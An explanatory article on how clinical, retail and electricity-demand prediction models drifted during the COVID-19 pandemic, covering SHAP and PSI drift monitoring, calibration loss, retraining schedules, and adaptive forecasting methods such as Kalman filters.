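Suppose the average predicted risk of admission is 30%. Knowing only that a patient is 80 years old raises it to 40%, knowing only that she came by ambulance raises it to 50%, and knowing both raises it to 70%. If age comes first, it adds 10 points and the ambulance adds 30. If the ambulance comes first, each adds 20. Averaging the two orders gives age a SHAP value of 15 points and the ambulance 25. Together they make 40 points, the gap between this patient's predicted risk and the average.

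With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could come. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give the general formula for an input j among p inputs:

S_j = Σ_T [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

T is a set of inputs already known, |T| is the number of inputs in it, and v(T) is the model's expected prediction given those inputs, minus the overall average. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before j. The second is how much the expected prediction changes when j is also known.

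The sicker mix of patients in the pandemic raised the predicted risks, and larger predictions come with larger SHAP values. Without an adjustment, many inputs would have seemed to become more important at the same time. Duckworth and colleagues therefore ignored the sign of each value and divided it by the total for that visit. In the example, age gets a share of 37.5% and arrival by ambulance gets 62.5%. Another patient with contributions of 30 and 50 points would have the same shares. A drawback is that an input's share can fall just because another input's contribution has grown, since the shares always add up to 100%.

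When the pandemic began, the weekly average shares of respiration rate, the triage discriminator and arrival mode rose most, while those of the two complaint fields and the number of existing conditions fell most. Respiration rate and the discriminator later eased, which Duckworth and colleagues read as a sign that procedures or record-keeping were still changing. Arrival mode kept its higher share, which looks more like a lasting change in who came. Fewer people were walking in, and the model had learned to associate other ways of arriving, such as by ambulance, with a higher chance of needing admission.

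The model's training ended before the pandemic, so a rising share for respiration rate means that the model's predictions depended more on that input, perhaps because nurses were recording it more often. Showing that respiration rate had become a better guide to who needed a bed would require the outcomes, and the share is calculated from only the model and the inputs. Duckworth and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe an input with a higher share as "proportionally more predictive" at the time.

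They also suggest recognizing concept shift by looking for falling accuracy while the SHAP shares stay steady. This is a sensible clue, but it requires outcome data, and it could not be tested at Southampton because accuracy and the SHAP shares had both changed.

### Whether it would have given a warning

Duckworth and colleagues claim that tracking SHAP values could prompt a hospital to retrain a model before its accuracy drops much. They also claim it could reveal an outbreak early, since respiration rate's share of the SHAP values peaked from December 2019, during the influenza season, and again in March 2020.

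The December peak supports the second claim but counts against the first, because the model's AUROC remained stable until the pandemic. A hospital that retrained whenever respiration rate's share rose would have retrained in December for no clear benefit. The study sets no threshold for an alarm, and 13 months of data from one hospital would hardly have been enough to estimate how often such an alarm would be false.

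The plotted inputs were also chosen with hindsight, because they are the ones that changed most after COVID-19 arrived. In January 2020 nobody could have known which to watch, and a hospital that watched all of them would have seen some jump by chance. Simpler figures moved at about the same time, including the share of patients with recorded vital signs and the number of visits. Visits fell by nearly half, which staff would have noticed without a model. The study does not test whether the SHAP shares moved any earlier than these figures.

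The case for tracking SHAP values is stronger when the change is hard to see. Mougan and colleagues simulated two inputs that were unrelated in the training data and slightly correlated in the new data, while each input's own distribution stayed the same. With 50,000 samples from each period, comparing the inputs one at a time detected no difference (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but comparing their SHAP values did, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. SHAP values are also unaffected by changes in inputs that the model doesn't use, which avoids some false alarms. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports that the approach detected changes in the inputs better than the best rival method in its experiments. But Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that, without outcomes, no method can determine in general whether a model has become less accurate.

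Other methods also detected the first wave late. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their detector compared the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's AUROC barely changed. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found a shift at seven Toronto-area hospitals in April 2020, when the wave and the lockdown were already under way.

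### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

No one in Southampton had to act on the admission model's predictions, but nurses at many American hospitals were answering alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model when the pandemic began. Wong and colleagues counted those alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems. They used a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

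| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Wong and colleagues attribute these changes to hospitals cancelling planned operations and to the remaining patients being sicker.

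The weekly figures help to separate the two. In the first week after the first case, the hospitals had 1,237 fewer patients but only 10 fewer alerts a day, as expected if the people who left or never came were mostly low-risk surgical patients. Having fewer patients can raise the share with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would be only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rise from 14% to 21%, about 410 extra alerts a day, must have come from patients with higher scores.

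Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from the count how many of the alerts were right. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that nurses there reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable". The hospital decided to switch the alerts off between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, while the numbers in the table were climbing steeply. As at Michigan, the share of patients with alerts generally rose at larger hospitals, but smaller ones varied more.

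Some of the extra alerts were probably correct, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis associated with the virus in 28% of hospital stays with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so a correct alert could still prompt treatment with antibiotics, which do not work against a virus. Even if every alert had been correct, nurses would have had more of them to answer than before.

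### Forecasting beds in London

When a sudden change means part of a model no longer fits, a hospital can replace that part instead of switching the model off. King, Farrington and colleagues (2022) describe a system at University College London Hospitals that takes this approach in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*. Four times a day, the system forecasts how many emergency patients will need a bed in the next four and eight hours.

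The system first estimates each patient's chance of admission, using one of 12 models chosen by how long the patient has been in the department. It then estimates how soon any admission would happen, adds up the chances across everyone present, and allows for patients who have yet to arrive. Planners get a range of likely numbers of admissions, which is more useful to them than a risk for each patient.

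The pandemic disrupted the timing in particular. Patients moved through the department quickly when it was quiet in spring 2020, and more slowly as it filled up again. King and colleagues therefore based the timing step on only the previous six weeks. They also retrained the admission models on visits after the outbreak. They later trained the version in daily use on data starting in November 2020, because the hospital was introducing same-day emergency care, a service meant to avoid unnecessary admissions.

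Before the pandemic, the eight-hour forecast made at 4 p.m. missed by an average of 4.0 admissions, compared with 6.5 for the usual method, a six-week rolling average. The version trained on pandemic data missed by 4.2, compared with 4.9 for the rolling average. The forecast's advantage shrank from 2.5 admissions to 0.7, mostly because the rolling average became more accurate. The forecast's average error also rose from 17% to 30% of actual admissions, which suggests there were fewer admissions to predict.

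These results show that a hospital can keep a forecast useful through a long disruption if it can identify which step has gone wrong. They do not show how the old system would have performed in March 2020, because King and colleagues tested each version on the last fifth of its period. For the pandemic version, that was roughly April to July 2021, after more than a year of pandemic data.

### Models trained before and during the first wave

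Retraining on the newest data carries its own risk if the change is temporary. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, studied this with models that predict death after surgery at a Munich hospital. Their XGBoost model, trained on patients from before the pandemic, had an AUROC of 0.951 on similar patients and 0.914 in the first wave. Without retraining, its AUROC recovered to 0.931 that summer and 0.944 in the second wave. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.144 to 0.074 in the first wave, then also recovered. Deaths stayed between 0.8% and 1.0% of patients throughout, so a change in prevalence could not mask the drop in performance as it had in Southampton.

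A second model, whose training data included the first wave, performed worse than the old one just after that wave. Its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.931 for the old model, and its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.052, compared with 0.150. Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early and should run the old and new models side by side for a time.

The advice is sound, but the evidence for it is weak. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the second model's training data. Andonov and colleagues had also chosen new settings for it, and it used 275 inputs, compared with the old model's 587. It scored lower even on held-out patients from its own training period (0.923), so the new settings may have hurt its performance more than the added first-wave patients did. The result just after the first wave also seems to rest on very few deaths.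 The model's sensitivity in that period was 46% (interval 19% to 75%), which matches predicting 6 of 13 deaths.

Training on newer data is not a simple remedy either. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, which also concerns deaths after surgery, found that every type of model tested got worse in the pandemic. Neither training on only the most recent data nor weighting the inputs made the models more robust. By contrast, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that, for deaths on general medical wards, a model updated after each detected shift had an AUROC 0.44 higher than one left unchanged. That difference is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, yet the same study reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for its original model across several groups of diagnoses.

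How well a pre-pandemic model works for current patients depends on what it predicts. Numbers of visits and cases have been difficult to predict. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* found considerably larger errors when it applied pre-pandemic models to 2022. *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning* trained a model on hospital cases of enterovirus, a common childhood infection, in Taiwan from 2008 to 2018. The model overestimated the average for 2019 by 2% and the average for 2019 to 2024 by 40%. The longer period includes the years when the infection almost disappeared, so part of the 40% error arose during the pandemic itself.

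Performance has declined less for some models that make predictions about individual patients. *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* describes a model that predicts infections caught in rehabilitation hospitals. It was trained on patients from 2018 and 2019, and its AUROC stayed at about 0.71 on patients from 2020 to 2025. This was an easy test, because neither the infection rate nor the main inputs had changed significantly between the two periods.

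Models built during the first wave have the reverse problem, because COVID-19 became less deadly for hospital patients. *Prospective study using artificial neural networks for identification of high-risk COVID-19 patients* reports that Mexican models trained on early data could still pick out high-risk patients in later waves. But Shappell and colleagues found that the death rate among patients with COVID-19 sepsis fell from 33.4% in spring 2020 to 14.9% in late 2022. A model that had learned the early death rate would probably have overstated the later risk about twofold, even if it still ranked patients well.

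The disruption also came at different times in different places. Perth, Western Australia, had its first major wave only in early 2022. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that an admission model trained on visits from 2016 and 2017 had its worst quarter there at that time, almost two years after the disruption in Southampton.

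## Six years of an admission model at one hospital

The Perth study followed one model for much longer than the Southampton study did. Williams and colleagues used records from the emergency department of a medium-sized hospital that treats adults and children. They trained an XGBoost model on the 133,814 visits of 2016 and 2017, then tested it unchanged on every quarter from 2018 to 2023, a total of 455,496 visits.

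The model uses only information available at triage, including the patient's age, suburb, means of arrival, urgency category, main complaint, and time since their last emergency visit and last admission. The researchers also took vital signs and warning words such as "seizure" from the triage nurse's notes. They counted transfers to other hospitals as admissions because patients awaiting transfer often occupy a bed.

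The researchers estimated each day's demand for beds by adding up the predicted risks of everyone who came that day, so ten patients at 30% count as three beds. The London system also adds up predicted risks, but its forecast includes an allowance for patients yet to come, which this total lacks. For each quarter, the researchers averaged the daily difference between this total and the actual number of admissions.

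| | Training years | 2018–2023, unchanged | 2018–2023, retrained half-yearly | 2018–2023, retrained quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Brier score | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The paper's abstract swaps the bed errors of the two retrained models. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients with similar predicted risk. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower values are better for both.

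### How the AUROC stayed high while the bed count went wrong

The unchanged model ranked patients slightly better in the six test years than in the training years. However, its calibration error nearly quadrupled, and its demand forecasts were off by more than seven beds a day.

Both results can be true. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day in the test years and admitted about 62 of them. If the model puts every patient's risk 3.6 percentage points too low, a patient who should be at 50% gets 46.4%, and one who should be at 20% gets 16.4%. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. A doctor looking at one patient would hardly notice the error, but over a day it adds up to 208 × 0.036, or about 7 beds.

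The real errors were less uniform than this, though most seem to have been in the same direction within a given quarter. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in the bed count but not in the expected calibration error. The bed error was 3.6 percentage points per patient, about three-quarters of the calibration error of 4.7 points. Recalibrating with a single constant chosen from recent visits might therefore have removed much of the error, but Williams and colleagues tested only full retraining.

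The rise in average bias from 0.04 to 7.42 beds exaggerates the model's decline. A fitted model gets the average risk in its training period almost exactly right, and days with too many predicted admissions cancel days with too few. Chance alone makes the errors on individual days much larger than the average bias. In the training years the hospital saw about 183 patients a day. If the model was well calibrated and one patient's admission did not affect another's, the variance of the daily error was about 183 times the Brier score, or 23.6. That gives a standard deviation of 4.9 beds and an average absolute error of about 3.9. By the same reasoning, the average bias of 7.42 beds in the test years implies a typical daily error of about 8. The model's daily errors therefore probably doubled, which is still a serious loss of accuracy for someone planning beds.

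The old model's AUROC was higher on visits from 2018 to 2023 than in its training years, but the retrained models did better on the same visits, reaching 0.892 and 0.893. Comparing the old model only with its own earlier score would therefore miss that better performance was possible. Later patients may have been easier to rank, or the retrained models may have benefited from having more data.

A change in the overall admission rate does not explain the bed error well. The hospital admitted 30.7% of patients in the training years and 30.0% in the test years, with a low of 28.1% in 2022 and a high of 32.5% in 2023. Multiplying the number of visits by 30.7%, without using any information about the patients, would have given yearly averages wrong by about 3.5 beds a day. Quarterly averages would vary more than yearly ones, so the 3.5 is not exactly comparable with 7.42. But it raises the possibility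 that by the later years the model's detailed inputs were making its bed count worse.

### Which inputs drifted

To find out which inputs had changed, Williams and colleagues used the population stability index (PSI), which compares the distribution of one input in two periods. One divides the input's values into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ_i (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i)

where p_i is the share of training visits in bin i and q_i is the share of new visits in the same bin. Here is an invented example for the time since a patient's last visit:

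| Last visit | Training share (p) | New share (q) | q − p | ln(q / p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a month ago | 10% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| A month to a year ago | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Longer ago or never | 70% | 50% | −0.20 | −0.336 | 0.067 |

The PSI is the sum of the products, about 0.18. Both factors are positive when a bin's share grows and negative when it shrinks, so their product is positive either way and changes in different bins can't cancel. Williams and colleagues treat values from 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and anything higher as substantial.

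The main complaint had a PSI above 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters. The time since the last emergency visit showed moderate drift in 2018 and 2019 and substantial drift in most quarters after 2020. Both were among the model's six most useful inputs. The patients seem to have changed little by comparison. Their average age rose by 1.7 years over the test period, with a PSI below 0.02, and the PSI for each vital sign stayed below 0.01. A domain classifier, a second model trained to tell the two periods apart, had an AUROC of 0.701.

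Williams and colleagues attribute the change in time since the last visit to patients returning more often. Some of the change could also come from the hospital's records. If they went back only a short time in 2016, fewer patients would have had an earlier visit on file then than in 2022, even if patients returned just as often.

A high PSI for the main complaint is also hard to interpret. Suppose the hospital renames a complaint that covers 5% of visits. The old name falls from 5% of visits to almost none, and the new name rises by the same amount. The formula is undefined at zero, so analysts usually substitute a small value such as 0.1%. Each bin then adds 0.049 × ln(50), or 0.19, and the PSI is 0.38 without any change in the patients. The alarm would still be justified, because a model that had never seen the new name would lose information, but the remedy would be to translate the new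 name back to the old one.

The PSI of the main complaint was a poor guide to when the model needed retraining. It was already high in 2018, when the unchanged and retrained models still performed about equally well. A hospital that retrained whenever the PSI passed 0.25 would have done so almost every quarter. Drift in the "time since last visit" variable matches the decline in performance better, because both grew after 2020.

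That match doesn't show that one caused the other. Williams and colleagues say that drift in these two inputs partly explains the loss of performance, but the PSI compares only inputs, and the admission policy may have changed as well. They also call the loss of performance itself "concept drift", which can be confusing because Duckworth and colleagues use that term for concept shift. In Perth, the inputs drifted and calibration got worse, but how much of the decline came from concept shift is unknown.

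### The first quarter of 2022

The unchanged model performed worst in the first quarter of 2022, when its AUROC fell to 0.844, about 0.03 below its six-year average, and its bed error reached 13.1. The AUROC had fallen by a similar amount in Southampton in spring 2020.

*Mobility data shows effectiveness of control strategies for COVID-19* (Berman, Algar and colleagues, 2023) reports that Western Australia kept its border closed until 3 March 2022 and that an Omicron outbreak began after December 2021. The case rate was still rising in mid-May, according to the Western Australia Department of Health's *COVID-19 Weekly Surveillance Report* (2022). The model's worst quarter therefore came at the start of the state's first major wave, before its peak. If infected patients had been the main cause, the second quarter should have been at least as bad. The hospital's preparations for the wave, or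 changes in who stayed away, could have mattered more, but the study did not test either explanation.

By mid-January, 94.1% of the state's residents had received at least one vaccine dose, and Williams and colleagues suspect that drift was greater in places with more severe outbreaks. But the wave can't have caused the whole decline, because the gap between the unchanged model and the retrained ones had been widening since late 2020, more than a year before the virus spread widely in Perth.

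### Why retraining did not stop the bed error growing

The two retrained models started out identical to the unchanged one. The researchers refitted one every quarter and the other every half-year, each time using all the visits so far, and tested them on the next visits. Quarterly retraining cut the average bed error by about 40%, and half-yearly retraining cut it by 46%. The bed error of both models still rose over the six years, while their AUROC improved.

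A likely reason, which Williams and colleagues also give, is that they never dropped old data. When they first retrained the quarterly model in April 2018, the newest quarter made up about 12% of its training visits. By January 2022, the training set had grown to about 436,000 visits, and the newest quarter's share had fallen to 4%.

Suppose the hospital used to admit 30% of patients with a certain complaint and begins to admit 40% in the last quarter of 2021. If those patients' share of visits stays the same and the inputs don't indicate the date, the retrained model will learn a risk of about 30.4%. After another full year at the new rate, it would still learn only about 32%. The ranking suffers less, because old visits still help the model learn that an elderly patient with breathing trouble is more likely to need a bed than a young one with a sprained wrist. More data can therefore improve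 the AUROC while outdated admission rates make the predicted bed count inaccurate.

Training only on recent visits would let the model adapt faster but would leave it with fewer examples of rare complaints. A compromise is to train on all the data and then recalibrate on the latest months. Williams and colleagues recommend testing shorter training windows and tuning the model on recent visits.

The half-yearly model's slightly lower bed error seems to have come from randomness in the fitting rather than from less frequent retraining. The two models had the same training data before every first and third quarter, and different data only before the second and fourth. The researchers used this pattern to isolate the effect of the extra retraining, which they estimated at −0.12 beds a day (95% confidence interval −0.71 to 0.46), so there was no clear effect. Most of the 0.46-bed gap between the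 two averages must then have arisen in quarters when both models had the same training data.

### Weekly retraining at a children's hospital

More frequent retraining made a difference at Perth Children's Hospital. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits from July 2018 to June 2019 and followed it for the next five years. The model combined several types of model and used a language model to process the nurses' notes. The researchers compared nine retraining schedules with no retraining.

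| Retrained | AUROC | Daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Quarterly | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Half-yearly | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years gave the same average AUROC as weekly retraining, but more than twice the bed error. A hospital that chose its schedule by AUROC would have had no reason to prefer either. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining, but every longer interval was. Each round took about five minutes on four powerful graphics processors, so for most hospitals, checking each new version before use would probably take more work than retraining.

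The study defines bed error as the average size of the daily miss, so overestimates on some days do not cancel underestimates on others. The reported figures look too low for this definition. With 187 visits a day and a Brier score of 0.113, the same calculation as before gives a miss of about 3.7 beds from chance alone, which is more than the weekly model's 2.57. The researchers may have let errors cancel within each week. The comparison between schedules is still useful if they treated every model the same way, but the figures should not be compared with those from the general hospital.

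Without retraining, the AUROC fell too, from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, so a shift can also make a model worse at ranking patients. The bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6, mostly because the model predicted too few admissions. In 2024 it predicted roughly 28 a day, while the hospital admitted about 38 children a day.

The admission rate had risen only from 19.7% to 20.9%, which accounts for about two of the missing beds. The rest were missing because the model's predictions had fallen while the real rate rose, which suggests that the meaning of some inputs had changed. Williams and colleagues found the largest changes in how admission related to triage priority, the main complaint, repeat visits and the area of the department where staff placed the child. Adjusting the odds for the change in admission rate would have fixed little of this, but a constant fitted to the model's recent errors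 could at least have corrected the total.

With weekly retraining, the bed error fell from 2.47 in 2019 to 1.78 in 2024, instead of growing as it had at the general hospital. The two studies differ in patients, models, measures and retraining frequency, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most.

### Long follow-ups of American veterans

Ranking also held steady while calibration worsened in records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) trained seven models on admissions from 2003 to predict which patients would suffer sudden kidney damage in hospital. They tested the models on admissions from the next nine years. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models predicted more kidney damage than occurred.

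Part of the cause was that the outcome rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions, as Van Calster and colleagues report. If nothing else had changed, the odds correction would multiply every patient's odds by 0.79, lowering a predicted risk of 20% to 16.5%. But the patients were also older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. As with EuroSCORE, a model could predict more harm for such patients while the actual rate was falling.

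The overprediction also depended on the type of model. It grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the neural network and in the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Davis and colleagues linked this difference to changes in how the inputs related to kidney damage. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018), only the neural network kept its calibration. Flexible models may sometimes stay calibrated longer, but the Perth model was also built from decision trees, and its calibration still deteriorated.

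The 2017 study advised hospitals to update a model when its performance starts to fall quickly, not only once or twice a year. Davis, Dorn and colleagues tried this in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) with three random forests that predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and tracked their performance on another 1.57 million operations, up to 2023.

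Their system updates its estimate of how predicted risks compare with outcomes as new results arrive. A drift detector signals when the calibration error grows and identifies the stretch of recent patients that reflects the new situation. A statistical test then uses those patients to choose the smallest adequate correction, which can be none, a new constant, or a fuller recalibration. Using only these patients avoids the problem the Perth researchers had when they retrained on everything and old patients diluted the correction.

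Over ten years, the system recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. All three needed an update in 2014, the first year after training. The death model needed one more in 2018 and none during the pandemic. The other two each needed two updates in 2020. A fixed half-yearly schedule would have meant about 20 updates per model, many of them unnecessary, and could still have been late to respond to a sudden change.

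Recalibration kept the predicted risks of death and pneumonia close to the observed risks, but did not restore the share of patients those models classified correctly. For readmission, it restored both calibration and the share classified correctly, but sensitivity fell below its original level. The readmission rate had dropped from 9.3% to 7.3%, so recalibration probably left fewer patients above the alert threshold, as it would have at the Kenyan hospital.

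An update that helps patients overall can help some groups more than others. About 91% of the operations were on men, so men's results largely determined when the system updated a model and by how much. Recalibrating the pneumonia model improved its calibration more for men than for women. The model's accuracy had also declined faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups, but the gap remained.

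## Shopping, payments and electricity use in the 2020 lockdowns

The veterans' surgical models needed between two and six corrections in ten years. In early 2020, companies that predict what people buy and consume had days to correct theirs. Grocers and electricity suppliers could adapt because they learned the true outcomes almost immediately. Lenders had to wait much longer for outcomes, and relief measures for borrowers changed what their records meant.

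### Empty shelves at Instacart

Phone cases, phone chargers and Lego had usually been among Amazon's ten most common searches. At the end of February 2020, products related to COVID-19 filled the list in several countries in less than a week, according to Heaven's MIT Technology Review article *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*. In the week of 12 to 18 April, all ten top searches on Amazon.com were for masks, paper products, hand sanitizer or disinfectants. Searches for these products peaked first in Italy, then in Spain, France, Canada and the United States.

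The figures come from Nozzle, a consultancy that helps Amazon sellers advertise. They show that shoppers' behavior changed, but not how much less accurate any model became. Companies disagreed about how badly their systems were affected. Pactera Edge, which sells AI consulting, said that "automation is in tailspin", while others told Heaven that their systems were still just about working, with some manual corrections.

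Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, uses a model to predict whether an item will be on the shelf, so that its app can suggest a replacement in advance. The model uses records from shoppers, who collect customers' online orders in stores and mark each item as found or not found. Vanian (2020) reported in the Fortune article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the company's accuracy measure fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. People were stockpiling toilet paper, wipes, eggs and cheese, so an item that had nearly always been in stock could now be missing. This is concept shift, because the same item in the same store had a different chance of being there.

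Instacart cut the model's training data from several weeks of marks to ten days at most. It also updated predictions every hour instead of every three, and adjusted the model's settings. By 9 June the measure was back up to about 85%, recovering three-quarters of the loss.

Instacart made three changes at about the same time, so it is unknown how much of the recovery came from the shorter window. The Fortune article also doesn't define the measure exactly. If it depends on how many of the ordered items shoppers found, it would have fallen when shelves emptied and risen when stores restocked, regardless of how well the model worked. In *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, Instacart later confirmed that its old model had struggled to keep pace and that the gap between predicted and actual availability had grown. All of this evidence is the company's own account and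 has not been tested independently.

### Ten days of data or a year

An invented example shows what a shorter window gains and what it costs. Shoppers normally find a certain brand of toilet paper on 95% of attempts. A shortage then cuts this to 20% for 20 days, after which supplies return to normal. Three simple models each predict the average rate over a fixed number of past days:

| | True rate | Last 10 days | Last 30 days | Last 365 days |
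|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| After 3 days of shortage | 20% | 73% | 88% | 94% |
| After 10 days of shortage | 20% | 20% | 70% | 93% |
| First day of normal supply | 95% | 20% | 45% | 91% |
| 10 days later | 95% | 95% | 45% | 91% |

Only the ten-day model adapts to the shortage before it ends, and it still greatly overestimates availability for the first few days. When the shelves fill again, it makes the largest error of the three, and the app would steer customers away from toilet paper that is in stock. The model with a year of data is almost useless during the shortage but nearly right as soon as it ends. The 30-day model adapts late to both the shortage and the restocking.

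A short window also makes the estimate noisier. If shoppers look for the item once a day, the ten-day model uses only ten marks, and one extra "not found" lowers its estimate by 10 percentage points. The same mark lowers the 30-day estimate by about 3 points and the yearly one by 0.3. A real model can reduce this noise by learning from similar items and stores, but a rarely ordered cheese will still have little recent data.

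The best window therefore depends on how long the change will last, which nobody knows at the start. Purchases that people bring forward are even harder to forecast. If households rush to buy washing machines before a tariff takes effect, sales will probably fall below their usual level afterwards, because many people who would have bought one in those months already have one. Forecasts based on data from the rush, or from before it, would then be too high.

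### How the French lockdown changed electricity use

Suppliers can store little electricity, so they rely on forecasts to match production closely to demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) measured how the lockdown affected these forecasts and how quickly different methods adapted. Its authors worked at EDF, the main French electricity provider.

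They began with the type of model EDF relied on, a generalized additive model. This kind of model adds up a separate effect for each input. The inputs included the day of the week, the time of year, several measures of temperature, and the load (the electricity in use) one day and one week earlier. They built a separate model for each half-hour of the day and trained them all on data from January 2012 to August 2019.

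From September 2019 to mid-March 2020, the forecasts missed by an average of 1.39% of the actual load. In the first month of the lockdown, the average error rose to 4.83%, and the model kept predicting too much demand. From mid-April to early June, the error fell to 3.12%.

The model used the previous day's load as an input, but this didn't fully correct its forecasts for the drop because it had also learned how load normally changes from one day to the next. Suppose Monday's load is usually 20% higher than Sunday's because offices and factories reopen. During a lockdown, Sunday's load is 45 gigawatts (GW) and the model predicts 54 GW for Monday, but the actual load is 47 GW because most workplaces stay shut. The lower Sunday figure reduces the forecast, but the model still adds the usual Monday increase. In France, every day of the lockdown came to resemble a Saturday. When the researchers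 let the model relearn its weights, the weight on the previous day's load fell most for Mondays and rose for Saturdays, which now followed unusually quiet Fridays.

### A forecast that corrects itself

Relearning the whole model from a few days of lockdown data would have been unreliable. Obst and colleagues therefore kept the shape of each effect, such as the curve that relates temperature to load, and adjusted only its size, which left about ten numbers to update.

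One way to update the sizes is to refit them every day while giving old observations less weight. An observation d days old gets the weight e^(−μd), where μ is the forgetting factor. With μ = 0.1, an observation from a week ago counts about half as much as a new one, and one from a month ago about a twentieth as much. This works like a training window, except that old data lose influence gradually instead of being dropped at a cutoff. The researchers chose μ by testing values on the last year of training data, which had no major disruptions, so it suited ordinary times.

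Their other method, the Kalman filter, also keeps track of how uncertain its current estimates are. With a single quantity to estimate, such as the general level of demand, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (actual load − forecast)

gain = P / (P + σ²)

Here P is the variance of the estimate's uncertainty, and σ² is the variance of ordinary day-to-day noise. When the estimate is well established, P is small and the filter treats most of an error as noise. A large P makes the filter move the estimate most of the way to the new value. Each observation adds information, so P shrinks, and a small amount is then added to P to allow for gradual change.

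Suppose the estimate is 60 GW, the noise variance is 4, and demand drops overnight to 50 GW. If P is 1, the gain is 0.2, so the next forecasts are 58 and then 56.7, ignoring the small amount added each day. If P is 16, the gain is 0.8 on the first day, and the next forecasts are 52 and 51.1. But the faster filter also reacts more to noise in normal times. A chance error of 2 GW would move its next forecast by 1.6 GW, compared with 0.4 GW for the slower one.

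Obst and colleagues kept that drawback from lasting all year by using a small P before the lockdown and raising it sharply once, on the day the lockdown period began. They specified the break themselves, rather than relying on the filter to detect it, because people in France knew that habits had changed.

They also tried to adjust the French model before data from the French lockdown was available. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so they measured how the weights of an Italian model had changed and applied the same changes, scaled to French demand, to the French one.

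The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual load.

| Method | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Gradual forgetting | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
| Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Italian correction alone | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
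| Weighted combination | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

In the first month, the Kalman filter removed about a quarter of the unchanged model's error without the break and 43% with it. In the later period it removed almost half, which brought the error close to its level before the pandemic. For several weeks before that, forecasts were still about twice as far off as usual.

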